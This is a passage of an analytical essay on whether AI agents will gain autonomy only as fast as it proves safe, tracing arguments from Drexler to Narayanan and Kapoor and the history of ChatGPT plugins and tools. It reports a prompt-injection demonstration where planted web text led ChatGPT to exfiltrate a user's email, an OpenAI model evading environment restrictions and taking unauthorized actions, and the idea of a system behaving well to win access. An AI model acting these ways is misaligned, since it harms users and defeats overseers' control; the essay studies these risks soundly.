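Carlsmith accepts that specialized systems may do much of the work, but he notes that they can form an agent together. In his example, limited systems share a chief executive's planning. Together they pursue higher company earnings within the law, as they were designed to, although no single component has that goal. Carlsmith also notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. A system could plan, understand how power works and cause serious trouble without improving itself or having unlimited goals.

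Drexler agrees that there is no bright line. He argues that a collection of services need not behave like one agent, particularly if some of them compete with or criticize the others. But he warns that connected services could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. He also thinks it possible, or even likely, that people will build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. An owner who wants more money may see a list of bounded services as a poor substitute for such a system.

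He is still right that a system made of parts has places where people can intervene. The company can test the earnings forecaster separately, cap the budget of whatever carries out the plan, and put a person between the two. This is an advantage over a single opaque system, but nothing obliges the company to use it, and some work is hard to divide because every part depends on a view of the whole. Carlsmith adds that a person makes little difference if their step doesn't meaningfully constrain the rest. An employee who approves every plan within two seconds, for example, doesn't stop the whole system from acting as an agent.

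### Barak's intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that a model trained to predict the next piece of text could be a general problem-solver with no goals of its own. For example, such a model might be given a year of physics papers and have to predict the next one, and it would need to be very good at physics to do this well. Barak compares the model to a forklift because it can add intelligence to whatever agent uses it. That agent can be a person or another AI, so his view is compatible with a market full of agents.

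He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from the amount of computation used to train it. Developers can run trillions of training steps on stored text, but they could not do so if the model had to take an action at each step and wait for the result. In 2023 he estimated that 99.9% of the computation for a system such as GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, with light further training to make it a useful chatbot. The proportions would be much the same for a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4.

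This is a good reply to Branwen's claim that systems learn best by acting, at least for models of that period. Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the outcome, so the predictor probably accounts for a smaller share today.

Barak writes about specialization, in which a large predictor does most of the computation and agents do the acting. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them. He also doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, or think that people must always stay in the loop. His argument even gives a seller a reason to add agency. If nearly all the cost is in a predictor the company already owns, turning it into an agent adds little expense.

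### Withholding agency by choice

Some people want developers to leave out agency even if customers would pay for it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world. They think removing tools such as a browser isn't enough, because a system might still come to influence events through its answers. A public forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a system that learned from its own forecasts might come to favor forecasts that cause what they predict. Their safeguards include training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world and asking it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

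Users of a Scientist AI cannot have it carry out tasks. Any laboratory could build one without its rivals' agreement, but it would replace agents only if the companies selling agents agreed to stop. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that a Scientist AI could also guard agents, predicting whether a proposed action would do harm so that other software can block it. This partly avoids the problem, because only the company running the agent has to agree, and it might do so to avoid accidents. The guard would also make agents safer to sell, so it could speed up their spread. Bengio and his co-authors also propose using a Scientist AI for research on still more capable AI, which they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

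Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. A nonprofit can turn down revenue from agents more easily than a company with investors, but other developers can still sell them. To compete for users, LawZero would need a non-agentic system whose answers were good enough to attract them.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It opposes systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. Companies could still sell agents that leave some control with a person, and each developer could give up the most autonomous designs without waiting for others. The argument is mainly ethical, however, and it offers a careful developer no protection from a rival that goes ahead. Applying the limit across an industry would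 require a law or customers who refuse to buy such systems.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, addresses competition more directly in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the main danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of these traits. He would accept a highly capable protein-design system with little autonomy, or a self-driving car whose abilities are limited to driving. Under his proposal, society would give up the general-purpose autonomous worker that many AI companies hope to sell.

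Aguirre doesn't expect companies to make this sacrifice alone. He wants governments to limit the computing power that goes into the largest systems and to impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties. The United States and China would eventually have to cooperate, and he thinks they could do so out of self-interest, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system nobody can control. That answers the competition argument if governments share his view of the danger. A government that expects to control the system, or doubts that its rival will keep the agreement, still has a reason to race.

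### Bounded products in the market

If bounded tools deliver most of the value, products that stop at a recommendation, or do one defined job and hand it back, should be able to compete with more autonomous ones. Suppose choosing an electricity contract takes a customer three hours unaided, and a tool that searches and drafts cuts this to ten minutes of reading and signing, a saving of 94%. Few households would pay much extra, or hand over their passwords, to save the last ten minutes, though a broker with thousands of customers might.

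Many agents do bounded jobs, so rising sales of agents would not be evidence against Drexler's view. A fairer test would compare products that do the same work with different amounts of human control. On his view, buyers should stay with the more controlled product for work where mistakes are expensive and the choices matter to them, even when a more autonomous product costs about the same. It would be evidence against him if these buyers switched to the more autonomous product anyway, or if companies selling bounded products kept removing the final human step without losing customers. Mitchell's and Aguirre's proposals to withhold agency depend on the same comparison, because the better bounded products sell, the less companies would have to give up.

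## The view that autonomy will be granted only as fast as it proves safe

Branwen expects people to hand work to agents as soon as it pays. Others agree that agents are valuable but expect people to grant them autonomy only as fast as it proves safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations are slow to trust software with important decisions because unreliable software loses them money. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell agents, argue that a company can extend autonomy in small steps and learn from each one.

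### Why adoption may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganized the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. A company can release a new model overnight, but its customers still have to find uses for it, change how they work and learn what goes wrong.

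They think the delay is longest where mistakes are serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis warning tool from the medical software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

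The sepsis tool also counts somewhat against their view, since hospitals were using it before anyone had shown that it worked. But it only issued warnings, and doctors still decided on the treatment.

Self-driving cars gained autonomy gradually, as evidence of their safety accumulated. They improve with practice, as did the game-playing program AlphaZero, which mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. But the process has taken over two decades for cars, because developers could put more of them on harder roads only after the previous stage had gone well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder delay for agents that book travel or deal with customers, where mistakes are less serious but still do some harm.

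Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such cases that a system will have to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down and never put it in charge of a factory. A household might similarly let an agent compare tariffs for a year before giving it any passwords. This staged approach works only if behavior on minor tasks predicts behavior on major ones. A system that behaved well in order to gain access would pass the early stages. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, while Yudkowsky and Soares are far less confident that anyone can catch it.

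Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that having a person review every action is unlikely to last, but they disagree with him about how much control remains without such reviews. A company can audit an agent periodically, monitor it for unusual behavior, restrict it to the data its job requires, and make its actions reversible. They expect companies to do this largely out of self-interest, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

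### How reliable is reliable enough?

Their later work tests part of this argument. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe testing agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions, made some of the tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

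Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability improved only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under identical conditions, and many did worse when the request was reworded. On one of the two test sets, most models did no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Recent models broke fewer explicit rules but still made financial errors such as incorrect charges.

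Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before people can stop worrying about how the remaining failures happen. For a broker that switches 10,000 households a year, that range runs from ten wrong switches a year to one every ten years.

Proving such a rate takes many trials. If an agent completes n independent jobs without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 jobs without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. A large AI company could collect that many in a day, but a small broker might never reach that number. The calculation also assumes that future jobs resemble past ones, which stops being true when the company adds a new tool or an attacker finds a new trick.

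Buyers who want reliability also need a way to recognize it. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the AI industry has neither good tools for measuring reliability nor a good definition of it. They recommend that companies require a minimum level of reliability before letting an agent work unattended, much as aviation requires certification, but their recommendation is not evidence that companies do this. A commenter on their post wrote that retailers usually discover unreliability after launch, when the same customer gets different answers to the same question on different days. That is an anecdote, but it is what one would expect if buyers can't measure reliability.

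Several parts of the argument are open to checking:

- Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation. They call the adoption rate a key metric to track, and rapid adoption in medicine or finance would count against them.
- Rabanser and colleagues admit that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in three years. They expect the climb from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the climb from 90% to 99%, so progress should look slower and slower on an ordinary scale.
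- Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The broader prediction is harder to test because it describes a median outcome over decades, without probabilities. A few years of fast adoption would therefore weaken it but not refute it.

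### Who pays for the mistakes

The claim that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense holds only if the business pays for the AI's errors. The electricity broker did better without human checks when it paid $400 of each $2,000 mistake and strangers paid the rest. Agents may make this problem worse because responsibility for an AI system's actions may become harder to trace as its autonomy grows, a concern Feng and colleagues cite.

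Narayanan and Kapoor concede that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list steamboats, mining, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. In each case, companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers had trouble judging how safe a product was. They argue that regulation ended these races by making companies bear those consequences, through inspections, liability or certification. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

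Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety can be good for business, again using self-driving cars as their example. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. They believe poor safety was part of the cause. But regulators took away Cruise's license, so its case is as much evidence that the law punishes poor safety as that customers do. They offer social media as a counterexample, because its harms, unlike crashes, are hard to attribute to a product, companies arguably neglected them, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. An agent that quietly signs a stranger up for the wrong contract seems closer to social media.

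Kapoor and Narayanan's case that autonomy will wait for safety therefore depends on competent regulation more than the slogan about business sense suggests. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking" and that federal action has been underwhelming even on widely supported measures such as auditing. They still prefer repairing the ordinary process to imposing emergency restrictions on what AI companies may release, which they consider costly and easy to get around. They also note that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its procedures.

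### Iterative deployment

OpenAI expects safety to keep up because people learn how to make AI safe by releasing it, an approach the company calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, the company says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as a single sudden leap. It therefore made sense to treat each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to require, and in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld a model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the present one.

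OpenAI tests a system, releases it, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to improve the safeguards and the next set of tests. Where the risks are too high for a general release, it suggests limiting the system to trusted users or a restricted environment, or releasing only something the AI has produced. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

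Iterative deployment is attractive because some problems appear only in use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that most observers were surprised when chatbots flattered users and sometimes fed their delusions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. But people had to suffer this harm before anyone could learn from it. Iterative deployment therefore suits mistakes that are visible, limited and reversible. Some mistakes by an agent with a bank account are harder to undo than a bad answer in a chat.

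OpenAI restated this view in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after testing a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions on its environment and took unauthorized actions. Existing tests missed this, partly because earlier models tended to stop when they met an obstacle. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks that followed.

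By OpenAI's account, the doctrine worked as intended here. The first grant was small, someone was monitoring it, and the company withdrew it. Withdrawing it was also commercially easy, because no paying customer lost a product they relied on. Withdrawing a popular tool from millions of subscribers would be a harder test.

### Intervening when it matters

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) calls balancing autonomy with oversight a central tension in agent design. *Trustworthy agents* (2026) adds that the autonomy that makes agents useful also gives them more chances to misread what a user wants. The company expects this risk and the risk of prompt injection to grow as businesses trust agents with more consequential actions.

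In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. It found that experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often, which it takes as a sign that they were still paying attention. It opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the academics Narayanan and Kapoor reach almost the same one.

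Being able to intervene is worth only as much as the speed with which someone notices a problem. Roughly,

mistakes before the agent stops = mistakes per minute × minutes until someone notices

If a planted instruction makes the broker's agent sign a bad contract every 30 seconds, and a supervisor notices after ten minutes, 20 households will already have bad contracts. At $2,000 each, the damage is $40,000. The broker could avoid most of this by holding every contract for an hour before submitting it, the kind of reversible design Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent's work is unusually easy to check in programming, because programmers can run and test code before releasing it, whereas checking it in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

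Anthropic also relies on the agent to stop itself. It trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The experiment by Rabanser and colleagues gives a reason for that caution, since an agent that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones won't reliably ask when it should.

### The seller as judge

A company that profits from giving an agent more autonomy also decides whether the last increase went well. OpenAI chose the tests for its long-running model, rated the severity of the failures and decided when to restore access. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, thought the 2025 statement subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If that is the rule, a lack of evidence counts in favor of release, and the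 company has less reason to look for evidence of danger.

A company could read the evidence honestly and still release a tool too early. If, like the broker, it expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage from a failure, it can profit from a tool at five times the risk it could accept if it paid for all the damage.

The developers have some good replies. OpenAI's statement also commits it to acting before risks fully materialize, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for proof of danger. The company disclosed its model's misbehavior and described what it had changed. A developer also has records of real use that outsiders lack, and it would lose customers if its agents got a bad reputation. Still, OpenAI leaves the hard decisions to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and managing severe risks, which it can revise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*,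 thought the statement strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

Outside checks would help more than better intentions. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not clearly defined what counted as human help. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody else could check the result. They still considered it further evidence that agents can work for long periods with little help. Anthropic is more open about the weaknesses of its study: it covers one company's models, Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic often can't see what its customers have built around the model. But outsiders have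 the figures only because Anthropic chose to collect and publish them.

### Three tests

If autonomy really does grow only as fast as it proves safe, the record of products since 2023 should show three things.

1. Companies relax oversight on evidence. Before a company drops an approval step or makes a more autonomous setting the default, it should have results showing that the agent makes acceptably few serious mistakes without that step. User impatience or a rival's launch would not count. Nor would evidence from programming be enough for an agent that handles money.

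2. Companies assess each large grant before customers get it. A grant is large if it lets a system do something consequential that it couldn't do before, such as run code, read private email or make purchases. The assessment has to cover the model together with the new tool, since an earlier test of the model alone, or a study published months after launch, leaves out the risk that the grant created.

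3. Companies withdraw grants that go wrong. A company should remove or narrow a tool when it causes serious harm, even a profitable one, and restore it only after fixing the cause. A low number of withdrawals could mean that little went wrong or that companies tolerated the failures, so the useful cases are those in which a failure is already public.

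## 2023 to mid-2024: plugins, browsing and code execution

People gave language models tools before any company sold such systems. Branwen recalls that in June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to developers, someone connected the model to a computer's command line and tried to make it run on its own. In late 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a research system that searched the web before answering.

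The startup Adept wanted a model that could do whatever a person can do at a computer. Its *ACT-1* (2022) presents a model trained to use software. The model worked through a Chrome browser extension, which gave it its own version of the page and let it click, type and scroll. In one demonstration, a single typed request replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Adept acknowledged that such a model could do harm if people misused it or if it did things its users didn't want, and promised to release it in stages. On March 14, 2023, Adept announced $350 million in new funding. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day, and soon took a quicker route to a similar goal by connecting ChatGPT to services that other companies already ran.

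### The plugin launch

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on March 23, nine days after GPT-4. Most of them linked ChatGPT to another company's service, and that company had little work to do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) sets out how they worked:

1. The company provided an API, an interface through which other software can use its service. An existing one would do.
2. It wrote a specification of the API and a short file describing the plugin, with one description for people and another for the model.
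3. The user chose which plugins to switch on when starting a conversation.
4. ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the text that the model received.
5. The model called a plugin when it judged that the request needed one, and used the result in its answer.

Users could enable at most three plugins at once, according to a guide from MIT Sloan, and the model might not use any of them.

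Twelve companies supplied the first plugins: Expedia and Kayak for travel, Instacart for groceries, OpenTable for restaurants, Klarna and Shopify for shopping, Wolfram for calculations, as well as FiscalNote, Milo, Slack, Speak and Zapier. Zapier expanded what ChatGPT could access the most, because it connects to many other programs, including Gmail.

OpenAI ran two plugins itself and limited both. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, because OpenAI thought transactions left more room for security problems. An electricity customer could have used it to compare tariffs but not to apply for one. The other plugin, Code Interpreter, let the model write and run Python programs, for example to analyze an uploaded spreadsheet. The programs ran in a sandbox with no internet access and a cap on computing resources. OpenAI admitted that cutting off the internet made the tool less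 useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

The company was less strict with other firms' plugins. It mentioned booking flights and ordering food as possible uses, though it had kept its own browser from making that kind of transaction. One reason to treat them differently is that a grocery plugin can make only the calls its owner designed, while a browser that submits forms can do so on any website. That argument is weaker for a plugin like Zapier, which can give access to a user's email.

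OpenAI disclosed that, before the launch, its staff and outside testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions, misuse the information they received and carry out sophisticated prompt injection. It also warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model in new domains". It cited these findings as a reason to start with a small group from a waitlist, in line with its policy of iterative deployment.

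OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for going ahead: "Users have been asking for plugins since we launched ChatGPT". Altman called plugins "a heavily requested feature", The Decoder reported. The announcement cited an OpenAI working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. This fits Branwen's account of why a company would add tools, although OpenAI gave no figures for the demand. Outside the company, a writer for Every's *OpenAI* guessed that everyone would soon be using ChatGPT with plugins, or something like it, almost every day.

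The nine-day gap between GPT-4's release and the plugins announcement shows how soon after a major release OpenAI was willing to start offering tools, but it is weaker evidence of how long they took to build. OpenAI must have begun work on plugins well before GPT-4's release on March 14, and its announcement doesn't name the underlying model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the browser, Code Interpreter and the third-party plugins each as an "experimental model" that could use that tool, so some extra training may have been involved.

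On May 12, OpenAI began giving all ChatGPT Plus subscribers access to browsing and more than 70 third-party plugins, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023). The waitlist had lasted seven weeks. Later that month, Microsoft adopted the same kind of plugin for its Bing chatbot and Windows assistant, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus is getting a massive upgrade*.

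A week after the wider release, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote about a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger had planted instructions on a web page. When ChatGPT read the page through one plugin, it used a second plugin to fetch the user's email and passed the contents to an outsider. Neither plugin could have done this alone, which suggests that checking plugins one at a time would miss some of the danger, and 70 plugins form 2,415 pairs.

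### Auto-GPT and function calling

Other programmers built agents on OpenAI's models without waiting for plugins. In spring 2023 hobbyists were trying Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop toward a goal set by the user. Its developers gave the example of starting and managing businesses to make money. By default the program stopped for approval after every action. According to the instructions in *Auto GPT*, users could type "y" to authorize one command, or add a number to authorize that many in a row. The program also had a continuous mode with no approvals, which the developers warned people not to use.

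The first public attempts with Auto-GPT mostly failed, but the project showed that people outside the company that developed a model could decide how much autonomy it gets. OpenAI had added no tools to GPT-4 and changed no settings. Anyone with paid access to the model and some programming skill could run it in a loop without requiring human approval for its actions. A company that wanted to keep a released model from becoming an agent would have to police what its customers build, as well as restrain its own product teams.

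OpenAI instead made such programs easier to build. On June 13, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned (trained further) to recognize when a request needed a tool and to write the call in the right format.

Function calling falls somewhere between adding software to a finished model and training a new one. It came three months after GPT-4 and reused most of the work that had gone into that model. Applications that used the standard model names were due to switch to the new versions automatically on June 27. Many products therefore got a model trained to use tools whether or not their developers had asked for one, though it could call only functions that a developer supplied.

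OpenAI acknowledged that using tools safely raised open research questions, and pointed to a demonstration of prompt injection through a tool's output. It advised developers to take information only from tools they trusted and to have users confirm any action with real effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase. ChatGPT's plugins came with OpenAI's safeguards, but other companies did not have to follow this advice in their own products. Their users would see a permission prompt only if the company had chosen to add one.

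### Code Interpreter spreads, and browsing goes away and comes back

Code Interpreter had the smoothest history of the 2023 tools. OpenAI began releasing it to all Plus subscribers on July 6, less than four months after the first small group got it. By late August OpenAI had renamed it Advanced Data Analysis and was using it as a selling point for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. In March 2025 OpenAI added Python-based data analysis to o1 and o3-mini, which subscribers were already using.

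On July 3, OpenAI switched off browsing for everyone, less than two months after offering it to all subscribers. Some users had found that they could get paywalled news articles by asking for the full text of a web address, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*. OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners".

ChatGPT's browsing feature returned on September 27, after a 12-week absence, and left beta on October 17. In *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*, Lazzaro (2023) treated the return as the week's big AI story.

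In this case, OpenAI took away a tool that subscribers were using. It did so even though the paywall problem hurt publishers and arguably helped subscribers, which contradicts the expectation that a company will neglect harm to people who aren't its customers. But publishers can see what has happened to their articles and have lawyers, while the stranger who ends up with the wrong electricity contract has neither advantage. OpenAI kept the third-party plugins running after Rehberger's demonstration and treated that kind of attack as a problem to work on in the meantime. One explanation for the different responses is that the paywall problem was already happening in ordinary use, while Rehberger had shown only that an attack was possible.

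### Custom GPTs

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up for a particular purpose without writing code. The creator gave the GPT instructions and files to draw on, and chose which tools it could use. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) first took them for "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning standard GPT-4 with some ready-made prompts. After more use, he began to think the combination of features made them more than that.

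A developer could also connect a GPT to outside services through "actions", which worked much like plugins. Developers could reuse the description file from an existing plugin. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) gave the examples of linking a GPT to a user's email inbox or having it handle shopping orders. Altman used a GPT on stage to mock up a poster in the design program Canva, according to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*.

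The safeguards dealt mostly with privacy and harmful GPTs. Users decided whether a GPT could send their data to an outside service, OpenAI checked GPTs against its usage policies, and creators could verify their identity. The company wrote that GPTs would eventually "take on real tasks in the real world" and that it was important to "move incrementally towards this future", to leave time for safety work and for society to adapt.

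Two other changes on the same day probably affected more people. ChatGPT Plus subscribers no longer had to select browsing, data analysis or image generation before starting a conversation, because the standard version now included all three. The model was beginning to choose the tool instead of the user. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPTs as it courts developers, models for use cases* (2023) reported new tools for developers too. One of them, the Assistants API, helped other companies build assistants with tools into their own products.

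### Why plugins ended

Plugins disappeared from ChatGPT's home screen that same day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reported that OpenAI emailed developers just before Christmas to suggest rebuilding their plugins as GPTs, and that several responded by posting "RIP Plugins". The store for GPTs opened on January 10, 2024. After a notice on its forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins from March 19 and ended existing ones on April 9, a little over a year after plugins launched.

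In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI attributed the decision to "the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders". Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that OpenAI also claimed GPTs could now do everything plugins could. That explains why plugins had become redundant but leaves out OpenAI's reasons for wanting to replace them.

Altman had reportedly given a blunter explanation months earlier, at a meeting with about 20 developers. Raza Habib (2023), who ran the AI company Humanloop, wrote in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* that Altman said the usage of plugins, apart from browsing, suggested they did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them in their existing form. Altman thought many companies had believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. He also said that plugins probably wouldn't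 reach outside developers soon, although in March OpenAI had planned for this. Within weeks of the meeting, OpenAI released function calling, which lets a company put a tool-using model in its own product.

The remark is second-hand, and Habib's page now has only a note that OpenAI asked for the content to be removed. OpenAI may have objected because the conversation was private, not because the account of it was inaccurate. Altman also can't have had much data, since Willison was already discussing the remark on June 8, less than four weeks after plugins began to reach all subscribers. The remark is still credible because OpenAI acted as if it were true, keeping browsing and Code Interpreter but closing the plugin store.

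Willison likewise used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but had not kept using any third-party plugin. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Matt Rickard suggested that demand was weak partly because nobody had yet made an indispensable plugin, and partly because GPT-4 often chose the wrong plugin or failed to link several calls together. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time will complete a task that needs five correct, independent calls only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Rickard also thought that chat was the wrong way to use most of these services, because people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the website, while those who don't will struggle to steer the model by typing.

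Weak demand seems a better explanation than security. Gizmodo suggests security as a further motive, since researchers had shown that attackers could use plugins to steal chat histories and personal data. Security may have played a part, but if it had been the main problem, it would have been odd to launch a replacement and advertise that it could connect to an inbox.

The table puts the additions in order. GPT-4's release date was March 14, 2023, wherever it appears.

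| Date | What was added | Model beneath | Newly trained for it? | Safeguards at launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 23, 2023 | Third-party plugins | Not named at launch; later GPT-4 | Unclear ("experimental model") | Waitlist; testing for misuse; user switches on each plugin | Closed in March and April 2024; GPT actions took over the function |
| March 23, 2023 | Web browser | Not named at launch; GPT-4 by June | Unclear ("experimental model") | Waitlist; can fetch pages but not submit forms | Off from July 3 to September 27, 2023; standard in Plus from November |
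| March 23, 2023 | Code Interpreter | Not named at launch | Unclear ("experimental model") | Waitlist; sandbox without internet access | All Plus subscribers from July 2023; standard in Plus from November |
| Spring 2023 | Auto-GPT, by outside programmers | GPT-4 | No | Approval of each command, which the user could turn off | Continued as a free project |
| June 13, 2023 | Function calling for developers | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both released earlier in 2023 | Yes, by fine-tuning | Advice to trust few tools and ask users to confirm actions | Still the usual way to connect tools to OpenAI's models |
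| November 6, 2023 | Custom GPTs with actions | GPT-4 | Apparently not | Policy checks; user consents to sharing data | OpenAI began retiring them in 2026 |

### Which tools people kept

While plugins were still available, Branwen said they confirmed his view that economic pressure would turn tools into agents. He was right about how sellers would behave. OpenAI added new tools to its chat models within months of releasing the models, and when its most publicized attempt did poorly, it changed how it offered the tools and kept adding more.

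Branwen had less support from buyers. The tools that lasted helped ChatGPT answer better, by looking things up or doing calculations. Few people regularly used the tools for ordering groceries or booking a table. This is roughly what one would expect if Branwen's argument about intelligence were stronger than his argument about saving people's time, at least for the models of 2023. It also fits Drexler's view that people will pay for help with bounded tasks and see less need to hand over the final step.

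The failure of plugins is weak evidence about demand for AI systems that act, though. Many third-party plugins only retrieved information, so their unpopularity wasn't simply a rejection of software that acts. Plugins were also unreliable, awkward to use and available only to paying subscribers. An agent that fails two times in five is worth almost nothing, and its failure in the market doesn't show what people would pay for one that works. A fair test of demand had to wait for models that could reliably carry out a chain of actions.

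Custom GPTs never became a key feature of ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered ‘workspace agents’ for teams*. OpenAI presented workspace agents, which handle long-running work for teams, as their replacement. According to OpenAI, personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and some Enterprise accounts lost that ability on October 26, 2026. OpenAI reused the name "plugins" in March 2026, when it introduced plugins for Codex, its programming agent. These have since spread to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes them as bundles of instructions, connected apps and other extensions. One that OpenAI released in October 2026 can search a user's iCloud email and change their calendar events.

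## Late 2024 to 2025: computer use, connection protocols and browsing agents

The plugins of 2023 worked only with services that had an API, and many businesses had only a website meant for people. Each AI product also tended to need its own connection to each service. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate ordinary programs through the screen, and in November it published a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Within a year, OpenAI and Google had their own browsing agents and had adopted Anthropic's standard.

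### A model that can use a screen

Computer use lets a model operate a computer as a person would, by viewing the screen, clicking the mouse and typing. Anthropic opened it to developers in a public beta on October 22, 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The scaffold sends the model a screenshot. The model works out how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, and writes a call to click there. The scaffold carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot. Because the model sees only screenshots, it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

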